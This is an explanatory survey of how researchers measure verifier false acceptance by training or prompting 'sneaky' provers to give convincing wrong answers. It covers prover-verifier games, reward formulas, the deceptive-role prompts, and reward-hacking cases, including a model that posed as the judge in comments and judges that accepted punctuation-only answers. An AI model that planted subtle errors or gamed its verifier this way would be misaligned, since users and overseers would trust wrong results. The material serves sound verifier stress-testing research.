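# Measuring how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, using provers trained to deceive it

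## What is a false acceptance, and what does soundness require?

A verifier is a model, a program or a person that decides whether another system's answer is correct. That system, called the prover, supplies the answer and reasoning meant to support it. Developers rely heavily on verifiers to train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a verifier passes or fails each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. Some verifiers compare the final answer with an answer key, some run submitted code against tests, and some are language models that read the solution and judge it.

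All of these verifiers make mistakes, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of them. A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one, which is called a false acceptance. False acceptances are especially damaging when the prover benefits from them, because a prover that has found one kind of wrong answer the verifier accepts can keep producing that kind. To measure how often this can happen, researchers build a prover, usually called a sneaky prover, and reward or instruct it to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct answers that the verifier accepts.

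### One problem, two solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sneaky prover on grade-school arithmetic in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). In one problem, flatmates Tom and Jerry want to paint a living room of 600 square feet and two bedrooms of 300 and 250 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers up to 400 square feet, and they split the bill evenly. The task is to find how much each of them pays.

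A correct solution adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, divides by 400 to get 2.875, rounds up to three gallons, and arrives at $150, or $75 per flatmate. The sneaky prover's solution uses the same steps but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25. That rounds up to four gallons, which cost $200, so each flatmate pays $100. Every step after the division follows from the one before it, and the verifier gave the solution a high score.

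The ground truth is whether an answer is correct, established independently of the verifier. Here the known answer is $75, and Kirchner and colleagues had a symbolic algebra program compare each final answer with the known one. Under that rule, a solution with a botched division can still count as correct. If the prover had written 2.9 instead of 3.25, it would have rounded up to three gallons and reached $75 despite the error. Most designers check only the final answer, but Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a choice, and that anyone who also wants valid reasoning should count accepting such a solution as a false acceptance.

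A verifier gives each solution a score, with a higher score meaning the solution is more likely correct, and accepts the solution if its score reaches a threshold. Suppose a verifier scores the $75 solution at 0.94 and the $100 solution at 0.81. With a threshold of 0.5 it accepts both, and accepting the $100 solution is a false acceptance. A threshold of 0.9 would reject the $100 solution, but it would also reject every correct solution that scores below 0.9, including some that are merely clumsy. The rate of false acceptance therefore depends on both the verifier and the threshold.

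### Why accuracy can look fine

Suppose the same verifier now reads 1,000 solutions, of which 950 are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, here 931 out of 950, or 98%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Its overall accuracy is 95.1%, only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of a verifier that accepts every answer.

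The false acceptance rate is also easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the table that share is only 30 out of 961, about 3%, because so few of the answers were wrong. If the same verifier gets 500 correct and 500 wrong solutions of the same kinds, it accepts 490 of the correct ones and 300 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy drops to 69% and 38% of what it accepts is wrong, even though its true and false acceptance rates are unchanged.

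In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found real verifiers in about this condition. They had 14 language models, the newest from 2025, judge model-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then compared the verdicts with human labels. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false acceptance rates were typically above 75%. Accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, 83.8%.

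*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing a judge by averaging the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. For the verifier in the table, this average is 69% regardless of the mix of correct and wrong answers. Youden's J, a related measure, subtracts the false acceptance rate from the true acceptance rate and gives 0.38. Both measures are better than accuracy, but neither can replace the two rates. A verifier that accepts 40% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones also has a J of 0.38, but it would behave very differently against a prover trying to fool it.

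### Whose wrong answers?

The 60% in the table describes the 50 wrong solutions that someone happened to collect. Wrong solutions from elsewhere could give another figure, so the source belongs in the definition. For a verifier v and a prover π that produces a solution z,

FAR(v, π) = P(v accepts z | z is wrong, z drawn from π).

The false acceptance rate depends heavily on π even without deception. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested a range of verifiers on solutions from a range of models and found that verifiers rejected a smaller share of the wrong solutions as the model producing them got stronger. For one verifier working without an answer key, Gupta and Joshi report that the rejection rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so the false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83%. Weak models tend to contradict themselves in obvious ways, while strong ones carry an early mistake through consistently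 to the end, much as the paint solution does. These are natural errors, meaning wrong answers from a system meant to answer correctly. A tester can also create a planted error by putting a flaw into a correct solution. The false acceptance rate on planted errors may differ from both the natural rate and the rate for a sneaky prover.

The formula also averages over individual wrong answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models each wrong answer as having its own probability of acceptance, and the average can hide how much those probabilities vary. For example, a verifier could have a false acceptance rate of 10% because every wrong answer has a 10% chance of being accepted. The chance that it accepts a given wrong answer in all of five independent readings is then 1 in 100,000. A verifier could also have a 10% rate because it always accepts a tenth of wrong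 answers and never accepts the rest. Requiring acceptance in all five readings then leaves the rate at 10%, and a prover that learns to give only wrong answers from that tenth raises it to 100%.

### From an average to a worst case

Soundness concerns that last kind of prover. Fix a class of provers Π, and define the soundness error of a verifier as the largest false acceptance rate that any of them achieves:

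soundness error(v, Π) = max over π in Π of FAR(v, π).

A verifier is sound against a class of provers when its soundness error, the highest false acceptance rate that any prover in the class achieves, is zero. In the relaxed sense, it is sound when that error stays below a small stated probability. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of one model's natural errors, 12% of the wrong answers from a model told to deceive it, and 70% of those from a model trained to deceive it. The average of the three rates is 29%, and the soundness error over the three provers is 70%. Adding a fourth prover that is bad at deception would lower the average but leave the soundness error unchanged. The average is informative only if the provers the verifier will face resemble the mixture tested, and a prover that benefits from false acceptance has an incentive to differ from it.

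Averages over problems raise a similar difficulty. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) distinguish a verifier's expected loss over inputs, the usual target in machine learning, from its loss on the worst input. In their example, a code verifier with low expected loss may still be reliably fooled by some incorrect program. How much this matters for the soundness error depends on whether the provers in the class can choose which problems to answer wrongly. Suppose a verifier can be fooled on only one of 100 problems. A prover that must answer every problem wrongly gets 1% of its wrong answers accepted, but a prover that is free to answer the other 99 correctly can give its only wrong answer on the weak problem and have a false acceptance rate of 100%. So if the class contains every possible prover, the maximum over provers already accounts for the worst problem.

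*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves a bound on the chance of accepting any one false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows, given certain assumptions about each check. It also reports two stress tests in which a language model was instructed to defend wrong answers, and the verifier, a second language model, rejected most of the defences. These test results apply only to the provers used, and the false acceptance rate for any one prover is only a lower bound on the soundness error.

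### Where the two conditions come from

Soundness, and its companion completeness, come from theoretical computer science. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, wanted a notion of proof broader than the kind one writes down in a book. They had in mind a proof explained in a classroom, where listeners can interrupt with questions. Their prover has unlimited computing power. Their verifier has to work quickly (in time polynomial in the length of the statement), but it can toss coins and ask questions, and it accepts or rejects at the end. Two conditions make the exchange a proof:

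- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, the honest prover gets it accepted with probability very close to 1.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover whatever gets it accepted, except with a very small probability.

Completeness asks only that one good prover exist, while soundness has to hold against all of them.

A small version of their own example, using the number 7, shows how a verifier can meet such a demand. When the squares of the numbers 1 to 6 are divided by 7, the remainders are always 1, 2 or 4, so 3, 5 and 6 are not squares in this arithmetic. A prover claims that 3 is not a square. The verifier secretly tosses a coin, squares a random number from 1 to 6, multiplies by 3 if the coin came up tails, and sends the remainder after dividing by 7. The prover must name the coin. This is easy when the claim is true, because heads always gives 1, 2 or 4 and tails always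 gives 3, 5 or 6. If a dishonest prover claims that 2 is not a square, the claim is false, because 3 times 3 leaves remainder 2. The verifier now multiplies by 2 on tails, which gives 1, 2 or 4 again, each as likely as on heads, so the remainder carries no information about the coin. Any prover, however powerful, can only guess. With twenty coins, it names them all correctly about once in a million attempts.

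With 7, the verifier could look for the square root itself. For very large numbers whose factors the verifier does not have, Goldwasser and colleagues knew of no efficient way to do so, and this is where the exchange is useful. The verifier does not need to trust the prover or know how it works, only to trust that its own coin flips are random. The journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), adds that repeating a protocol and taking a majority vote makes the remaining error as small as one likes. This works because each repetition uses fresh coin flips, so a neural network with a blind spot does not get the same benefit from rereading the same solution.

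Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, because it never accepts a wrong answer from any prover, but it never accepts a correct one either. Hammond and Adam-Day exclude it by requiring the error probabilities for completeness and soundness to sum to less than 1. Rejecting everything gives 1 plus 0, and accepting everything gives 0 plus 1. Accepting at random with any fixed probability also gives exactly 1, so the rule excludes every verifier that ignores its input. Gupta and Joshi cite a milder case from practice, a mathematics reward model called AceMath-7B-RM that accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong solutions in that test were planted errors, so the 2.0% is little evidence of how often the model would accept wrong solutions from a sneaky prover.

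### Learned provers and verifiers

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-designed protocol with one learned by two neural networks, a verifier and a prover. Training rewards the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. It rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct, so the prover helps the verifier when the correct answer is yes and tries to deceive it when the correct answer is no.

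The order of play matters. If the prover commits to its strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, it has to pick a rule that works against the best reply any prover can make, which corresponds to the maximum in the definition of soundness error. Anil and colleagues proved that in this version the game's equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that this result depends on restricting the players' strategies, and gave a problem where it fails without those restrictions.

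Anil and colleagues ran small experiments. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10-by-10 image of which it could inspect only a part, and the prover told it where to look. They did not rely on the verifier's accuracy during training, because a verifier can do well by picking up a giveaway in its opponent's messages without checking anything. Instead, they froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier from the adversarial game withstood the first attack completely and scored 0.99 against the second. A comparison verifier, trained with a prover whose goal was always to help it answer correctly, scored 0.0 against both. The paper labels these scores precision in some places and specificity (the share of negative cases the verifier rejects) in others. Only specificity fits, because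 both verifiers accepted every positive case and so could not have zero precision. On that reading, the false acceptance rate was at most 1% for the first verifier and 100% for the second. Anil and colleagues allowed that the first verifier might still accept false proofs that their attacks had not found.

In the language-model setting of Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier judges a solution instead of the fixed statement that earlier verifiers judged, so a sneaky prover can choose whichever wrong answer to the paint problem is easiest to defend. They define soundness against provers of the same model family as the helpful one because, they argue, people need to know whether they can trust a system of a given size, design and training. Neural networks cannot achieve even this, so in practice the researchers ask for a low false acceptance rate on wrong solutions found with limited optimization.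 The class Π then consists of the provers that someone can reach within an attack budget, such as a fixed number of training steps, samples or queries to the verifier. A larger budget can only add provers to the class, so the soundness error can rise with the budget but never fall.

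## How is a prover trained to be wrong and convincing?

A sneaky prover has to give wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which ordinary training does not aim for. In the game of Anil and colleagues, the prover always argued for the answer yes, so it was helping when the correct answer was yes and deceiving when it was no. A language model that solves a mathematics problem chooses its own answer, so training has to reward it for choosing a wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues worked out how to do this, and several later designs build on their training loop.

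### The training loop

Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems were grade-school mathematics with known answers, plus about 100,000 synthetic problems generated with ChatGPT. The researchers split the problems at random into two halves and trained the prover on one half and the verifier on the other. Without the split, the verifier could memorise the answers to the problems on which the prover tries to deceive it.

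Training runs in rounds, and each round starts with the verifier. For round 0, the researchers take the initial prover, a model they had already fine-tuned lightly on mathematical text, and prompt it with a few worked examples. The verifier learns from the solutions it writes. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of these. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, and each prover contributes equal numbers of correct and wrong ones. The verifier learns by comparing solutions to the same problem. For a correct solution z⁺ and a wrong solution z⁻ to problem x, training lowers the loss

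−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)),

where V is the verifier score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the correct solution scores 1.3 and the wrong one 1.0, the difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 57% that the correct one is better. A difference of 2 gives 88% and a lower loss.

This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers add a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. A score can still be any number, positive or negative. It ranks solutions to the same problem but has no built-in threshold for accepting them, so anyone who wants a false acceptance rate has to choose one.

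The prover trains next, while the verifier stays frozen. For each problem, the prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role at random. The prover writes a batch of solutions. A program checks each final answer against the known one, the verifier scores each solution, and a formula combines the two results into a reward. Proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then makes solutions with higher rewards more likely, with a small penalty for drifting far from the initial model. In the main run, this phase ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones.

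For the next round, both models return to their original weights. Only the collection of solutions changes, so if a later verifier is harder to fool, that should be because of the solutions it learned from, not extra training.

In both roles, the model is told to explain every step in detail to help a user understand the problem, then give a numerical answer. The sneaky role's prompt adds a passage that announces a dishonest mode and presents the deception as a study aid. In this mode, the model is told to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, without pointing it out, and to keep the rest as detailed and coherent as possible. The passage also warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious or the answer stays the same.

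### Two conditions on the reward

The prompt gives the prover a starting point, and the reward determines where training takes it. Kirchner and colleagues write the reward as r(v, q), where v is the verifier score. The value of q is 1 if the solution fits the role, meaning correct for the helpful role and wrong for the sneaky one, and 0 otherwise. They set two conditions:

- **Fit comes first:** r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂. Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not.
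- **Among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more:** r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

If the reward broke the condition on fit, a sneaky prover could do well by writing convincing correct solutions. If it ignored the verifier's score, the prover could do well with any wrong answer, however absurd the reasoning. Their theorem linking the game to completeness and soundness assumes both conditions, but only one of the three rewards they tried comes close to meeting them.

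*Signed relative convincingness* starts by subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score, which gives a relative score V′. A solution with an above-average score earns V′ if it fits the role and −V′ if it does not. Every other solution gets −1, whether or not it fits:

The prover's reward R depends on V′ and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. When V′ > 0, R is V′ if the solution fits the role and −V′ if it does not. When V′ ≤ 0, R is −1 in either case.

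*Correctness-gated convincingness* gives a solution its verifier score if it fits the role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. The researchers set the penalty at −2, which in practice was below all the verifier's scores:

R = V if the solution fits the role; −2 if it does not.

The remaining reward is the verifier score alone, R = V, with no roles and no check of whether the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues call training with it "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it.

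### One batch under three rewards

Suppose the prover in the sneaky role writes four solutions to the paint problem from the previous section, where the right answer is $75. Solution A makes the division error and reaches $100. Solution B is correct and clear. Solution C leaves out the living room and reaches $50, and solution D is correct but clumsy. The verifier scores below are invented and average 0.5.

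| Solution | Answer | Verifier score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100, wrong | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | $75, correct | 1.3 | −0.8 | −2 | 1.3 |
| C | $50, wrong | −0.4 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| D | $75, correct | 0.1 | −1 | −2 | 0.1 |

Solution A has a relative score of 0.5 and gives a wrong answer, as the sneaky role requires, so its signed reward is 0.5. Solution B has a relative score of 0.8 but gives the right answer, so its reward is −0.8. In the helpful role, A would get −0.5 and B would get 0.8. Solutions C and D score below average and get −1 each.

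The signed reward breaks the condition on fit here, because B earns more than C even though C fits the role and B does not. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this deliberately because they wanted to put being convincing ahead of fitting the role, and they found that this helped training converge. The order of B and C also depends on the size of the scores. If B's relative score were 1.5, its reward would be −1.5, which is less than C's.

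Reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely when its reward is above the expected reward for that problem, which the batch average roughly approximates. The signed reward averages −0.575, and only A is above that. The correctness-gated reward averages −0.85, and both A and C are above that, so training also makes C, the wrong but unconvincing solution, more likely. Score alone averages 0.5, and A and B are above that, so training makes both convincing solutions more likely, including the correct one.

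Kirchner and colleagues' training results fit this calculation. Under the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky role's accuracy fell quickly, while its scores rose more slowly than under the signed reward. They suspect that the two roles had developed styles that are easy to tell apart. A verifier trained on such solutions can learn to recognise the sneaky style without checking any arithmetic, which gives it little protection against a wrong solution in the helpful style.

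To look for this, they trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. They scored it by the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of solutions, one from each role, so 0.5 is guessing. Under the signed reward, this probability came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to separate throughout. The researchers acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have made the correctness-gated reward work. They kept it for attacking finished verifiers, where it does not matter whether the verifier could learn from the solutions.

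### Why rewarding the score alone can end in wrong answers

The score-only reward does not require a wrong answer, and in the batch above a correct answer receives the highest reward. Even so, Kirchner and colleagues could run each round of this training until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains how a prover is trained to be wrong and convincing when the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The expected reward is G + H. Moving ten percentage points from G to H does not change the expected reward, so the reward does not discourage wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

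Which kind of answer wins then depends on which is easier to make more likely. In the simplest case the model chooses among three answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted and one rejected, and training adjusts a separate weight for each. Following the gradient of the reward then gives

d/dt log(H/G) = (1 − G − H)(H − G).

Training reinforces what the model already samples often, so whichever accepted answer starts out more common increases its lead, even if it is the correct one.

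In a neural network, answers share weights, so making correct answers more likely can also make similar wrong ones more likely. The general condition that Moya and colleagues derive has two terms. The first is never negative and, other things equal, grows with the share of accepted answers that are already wrong, so existing errors can lead to more errors. The second depends on whether a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers, and it can increase or reduce errors. In one of their simulations, correctness rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and later fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

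They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% of the outputs were correct. Because this verifier accepts every correct output, it accepted 97.2 of every 97.8 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 99%. The researchers had made it easy for the model to learn to get only the last two digits right. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and wrong ones before them, and the model's earlier training had included equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that pass the verifier.

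A language-model judge can be exploited without any such hint. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A frozen, weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments to its solutions in which it posed as the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

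Their experiment with a deceptive prompt is more relevant to building a sneaky prover. They told the model to give a wrong final answer but still rewarded it only for the judge's approval. At first the model complied, making unexplained leaps and careless omissions, and it sometimes revealed that it was supposed to be wrong. Later in training it ignored the instruction, solved the problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as a model with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problems was the easier way to win the judge's approval. A sneaky role that exists only in the prompt can therefore disappear in training. The signed and correctness-gated rewards check the prover's answer against the known answer to prevent this.

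Rewarding a prover only for the verifier's score can also degrade the reasoning behind its answers. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which features of the request had determined the decision. One of their flawed verifiers checked whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 steps of training with this verifier, the explanations received an average score of 0.940 from it, while their true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to add unnecessary features, for example citing eight when three were enough. Training on the exact measure instead raised quality to 0.871. In ten further runs with other models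 and settings, the flawed verifier always did worse than the exact one, but by amounts that varied too much to predict.

A prover trained only on the verifier's score may keep giving correct answers if the verifier is hard to fool, which leaves few wrong answers for measuring the false acceptance rate. This method's advantage is that it resembles ordinary training against an imperfect verifier, where nobody asks for wrong answers either.

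### Two roles in one set of weights

In the main training loop, the helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different prompts. Using one model saves memory and gives both roles the same abilities, which suits a definition of soundness that covers provers of the same family. But an update that makes the sneaky role more deceptive also changes the weights the helpful role uses, and vice versa. Kirchner and colleagues found that the helpful role's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because of the shared weights. Kenton and colleagues raise the same concern about their debate experiments, in which one model both wrote solutions and criticized them.

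In later rounds, the sneaky role needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored well. The verifier may have become harder to fool, or training the same weights for the helpful role may have worked against the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate provers that had only the sneaky role, one with each of the three rewards, and used them to attack the finished verifiers.

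A tester who needs only the false acceptance rate can train a prover solely in the sneaky role from the start, since the helpful role does not strengthen the attack. The helpful role is still useful for measuring the true acceptance rate.

### Handing the sneaky prover the right answer

To be sure of giving a wrong answer, the sneaky prover needs some idea of the right one, so part of its training goes into solving the problem. The helpful prover has to solve the problem too, and must also present its answer in a way the verifier can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses both difficulties by removing problem-solving from the game.

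They were mainly concerned with the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, against about 80% for a model trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy from making solutions easy to check is called the "legibility tax". In the decoupled game, Kim and Lee first train a solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's rough work. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer and present it convincingly. In its sneaky role, it has to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and its prompt includes the right one.

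The prompt for the sneaky role is more explicit about its purpose than the one Kirchner and colleagues used. It describes a game against a verifier in which the goal is deception. The translator must give a wrong final answer, but it may either follow the solver's reasoning or invent a flawed solution of its own. It has the right answer, so it can check whether the solver is correct. If the solver is wrong, the translator can make that mistake more convincing. Otherwise, the translator has to introduce a mistake.

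The models were much smaller than OpenAI's. Llama-2-7b-chat served as solver and translator, and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. They used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school math problems, with half for training the verifier and half for the solver and translator. The solver generated 16 solutions to each problem. In every round, the verifier learned from the translators of all rounds so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before.

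Kim and Lee adapted the signed reward. They sample four rewritings at a time and rescale the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the sneaky role, a wrong solution with an above-average score earns its rescaled score, and every other solution gets −2. In the batch above, only solution A would earn a positive reward. Solution B, which is correct and convincing, would get −2, as would C and D. A correct solution can therefore never earn more than a wrong one, although both can get −2.

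For the faithful role, Kim and Lee's experiments use a different reward from their theory. They prove that, in a game where the verifier commits first, the equilibria are exactly the outcomes in which the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The proof assumes that a higher score always earns a faithful translation more, even when the solver's answer is wrong. A faithful translator would then have the same job as a sneaky one on every problem the solver got wrong. In the experiments, they reversed the sign for above-average scores on those problems, so that making a wrong answer more convincing earned less.

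On 1,024 test problems, the untrained model was right 9.6% of the time and the trained solver 57.0%. The decoupled system, the solver plus the faithful translator, reached 56.9%. It matches the solver so closely largely by design, because the translator is meant to copy the solver's answer, and it did so in 99.8% of cases. The paper's version of the standard game, in which one prover both solves and explains, reached only 22.3%.

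The 22.3% does not come from an exact replication of OpenAI's experiment. Kim and Lee used smaller models, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, a different loss for the verifier and different prompts. They also gave the sneaky prover in the standard game the right answer and rescaled its scores, because training was otherwise too slow. Both sneaky provers therefore had the right answer, so the gap between 22.3% and 56.9% does not measure the effect of providing it. Kim and Lee add that their standard prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low accuracy.

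In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. Kim and Lee take this as a sign that the verifier had become more robust. But their two translators share weights, so their result is open to the same doubt as the slower attacks at OpenAI, and they did not train a separate sneaky translator to resolve it.

Their sample solutions show what the sneaky translator learned. In one problem, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. Before training, the sneaky translator reached 168, added 42 again to get 210, and ended by saying in its solution that the verifier would be convinced. After eight rounds, it calculated 3 times 42 and gave the result, 126, as the total, leaving out yesterday's books. The untrained solver had made the same mistake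 without being instructed to deceive, so a sneaky prover can learn to make errors that also occur without such instruction.

The faithful translator's solution after eight rounds is less reassuring, because it also works out 42 and 126 but then states the answer, 168, without showing the addition. Apart from small differences in wording, the two solutions differ only in their last number, so a verifier can tell which is correct only by doing the addition itself. Kim and Lee describe the faithful solutions as shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people found them easier to check.

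Supplying the right answer may also make the measured false acceptance rate too high for a model that has to work out the answer itself. A prover can always ignore the answer, so the best prover that has it is at least as deceptive as the best one that does not. The difference should be small for a capable model on easy problems.

### Other provers with a deceptive role

Several other designs from 2025 and 2026 train or imitate a deceptive role without having it write whole solutions. In *SPC* (2025), a sneaky generator rewrites a single step of a solution to make that step wrong. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) gives the deceptive role to a critic. A prover discusses its own solution with either a helpful critic or a misleading one, and must decide which objections to take seriously. The prover can fail by abandoning sound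 reasoning or by keeping a wrong answer.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the idea to classification. Two provers, Merlin and Morgana, each choose a few of the concepts that a program has extracted from an input, and a classifier called Arthur sees only those. Merlin's selection should lead Arthur to the right class and Morgana's to a wrong one, though Arthur can decline to answer to avoid being misled. During training, the provers' selections are continuous numbers, so the researchers can calculate how a small change in a selection would affect Arthur's output and adjust Morgana directly. A language model writes its solution in discrete tokens, which prevents this direct calculation, so Kirchner and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

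The word "sneaky" can also describe a model that tries to cause false rejection. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), one model searches for evidence and another either answers from it or abstains. The sneaky searcher tries to supply evidence that is sufficient but so difficult that the answering model wrongly abstains. The training approximates this searcher by adding noise to the evidence, without training a separate adversary. This prepares the answering model against false rejection, a failure of completeness, but doesn't address how often it would accept a wrong answer.

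## What other ways are there to produce deliberate errors?

Training a sneaky prover is expensive. There are cheaper ways to produce wrong answers for a test, but most of them adapt less to the verifier. A tester who plants errors without checking which ones the verifier misses will find its weaknesses only by luck. The tester can search for those weaknesses directly by keeping the missed errors and building on them. The table lists the methods from least to most adaptive.

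| Method | Access to the verifier | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting a flaw in a correct solution | None | Correct solutions and a check that each flaw is real | Weaknesses that have nothing to do with a local flaw |
| Instructing a model to be wrong | None, though reading the verifier's tests helps | A few model calls per problem | Anything the model does not find in a few attempts |
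| Human red-teamers | A copy to try errors on | Skilled labour | Mistakes that models make and people do not |
| Choosing the most convincing of many wrong samples | A score for each sample | Many samples and scores per problem | Errors the model hardly ever makes unprompted |
| Learning from the verifier's verdicts | Hundreds or thousands of verdicts | A long search or a training run | Weaknesses the search never comes near |

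### Planting a flaw in a correct solution

In code, a simple script can plant errors. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) took reference solutions from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, and made copies with one change each, such as a swapped comparison or an index off by one. It kept a copy only if the copy failed at least one hidden test and the original passed them all, which left 7,358 bugs across 726 problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, a small coding model, classified 62% of the held-out buggy programs as buggy, so its false acceptance rate was about 38%.

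A language model can write errors that a script cannot. In *FormalRewardBench*, Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write wrong proofs for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The model made small changes to correct proofs, added misleading comments to faulty ones, imitated common mistakes of theorem-proving models and wrote long proofs that fail somewhere. It also answered in Python, which is not a Lean proof even if it computes the right number. Strictly speaking, only the small changes are planted errors, because the other proofs were never correct. Lean's checker confirmed every error except the Python ones.

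The benchmark has 250 pairs of one correct and one wrong proof, and a verifier passes a pair if it scores the correct proof higher. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, passing 70.1% of pairs, on errors it had written itself. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, passed 13.7%. A tie counts as a failure, so a verifier can score below the 50% expected from random guessing. The comparison involves no threshold for accepting a proof, so these figures are not false acceptance rates.

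Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the marking schemes of competition problems instead. People first introduced errors into reference solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad so that each would lose particular points, producing 48 faulty proofs. A model then did the same on a larger scale, using the marking scheme, a target score and one human example. It criticized and revised its work until it had no more criticisms, but got no feedback from the verifiers under test. When experts graded 50 of the model's proofs, their grade matched the intended one exactly 67% of the time and was within one point 83% of the time. The mismatch matters more for testing partial credit than for testing whether a verifier notices that a proof is flawed.

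Planting flaws in correct solutions misses some of a verifier's weaknesses, because it never produces answers that contain no solution at all. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, accepted answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. Two large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" alone 60–90% of the time.

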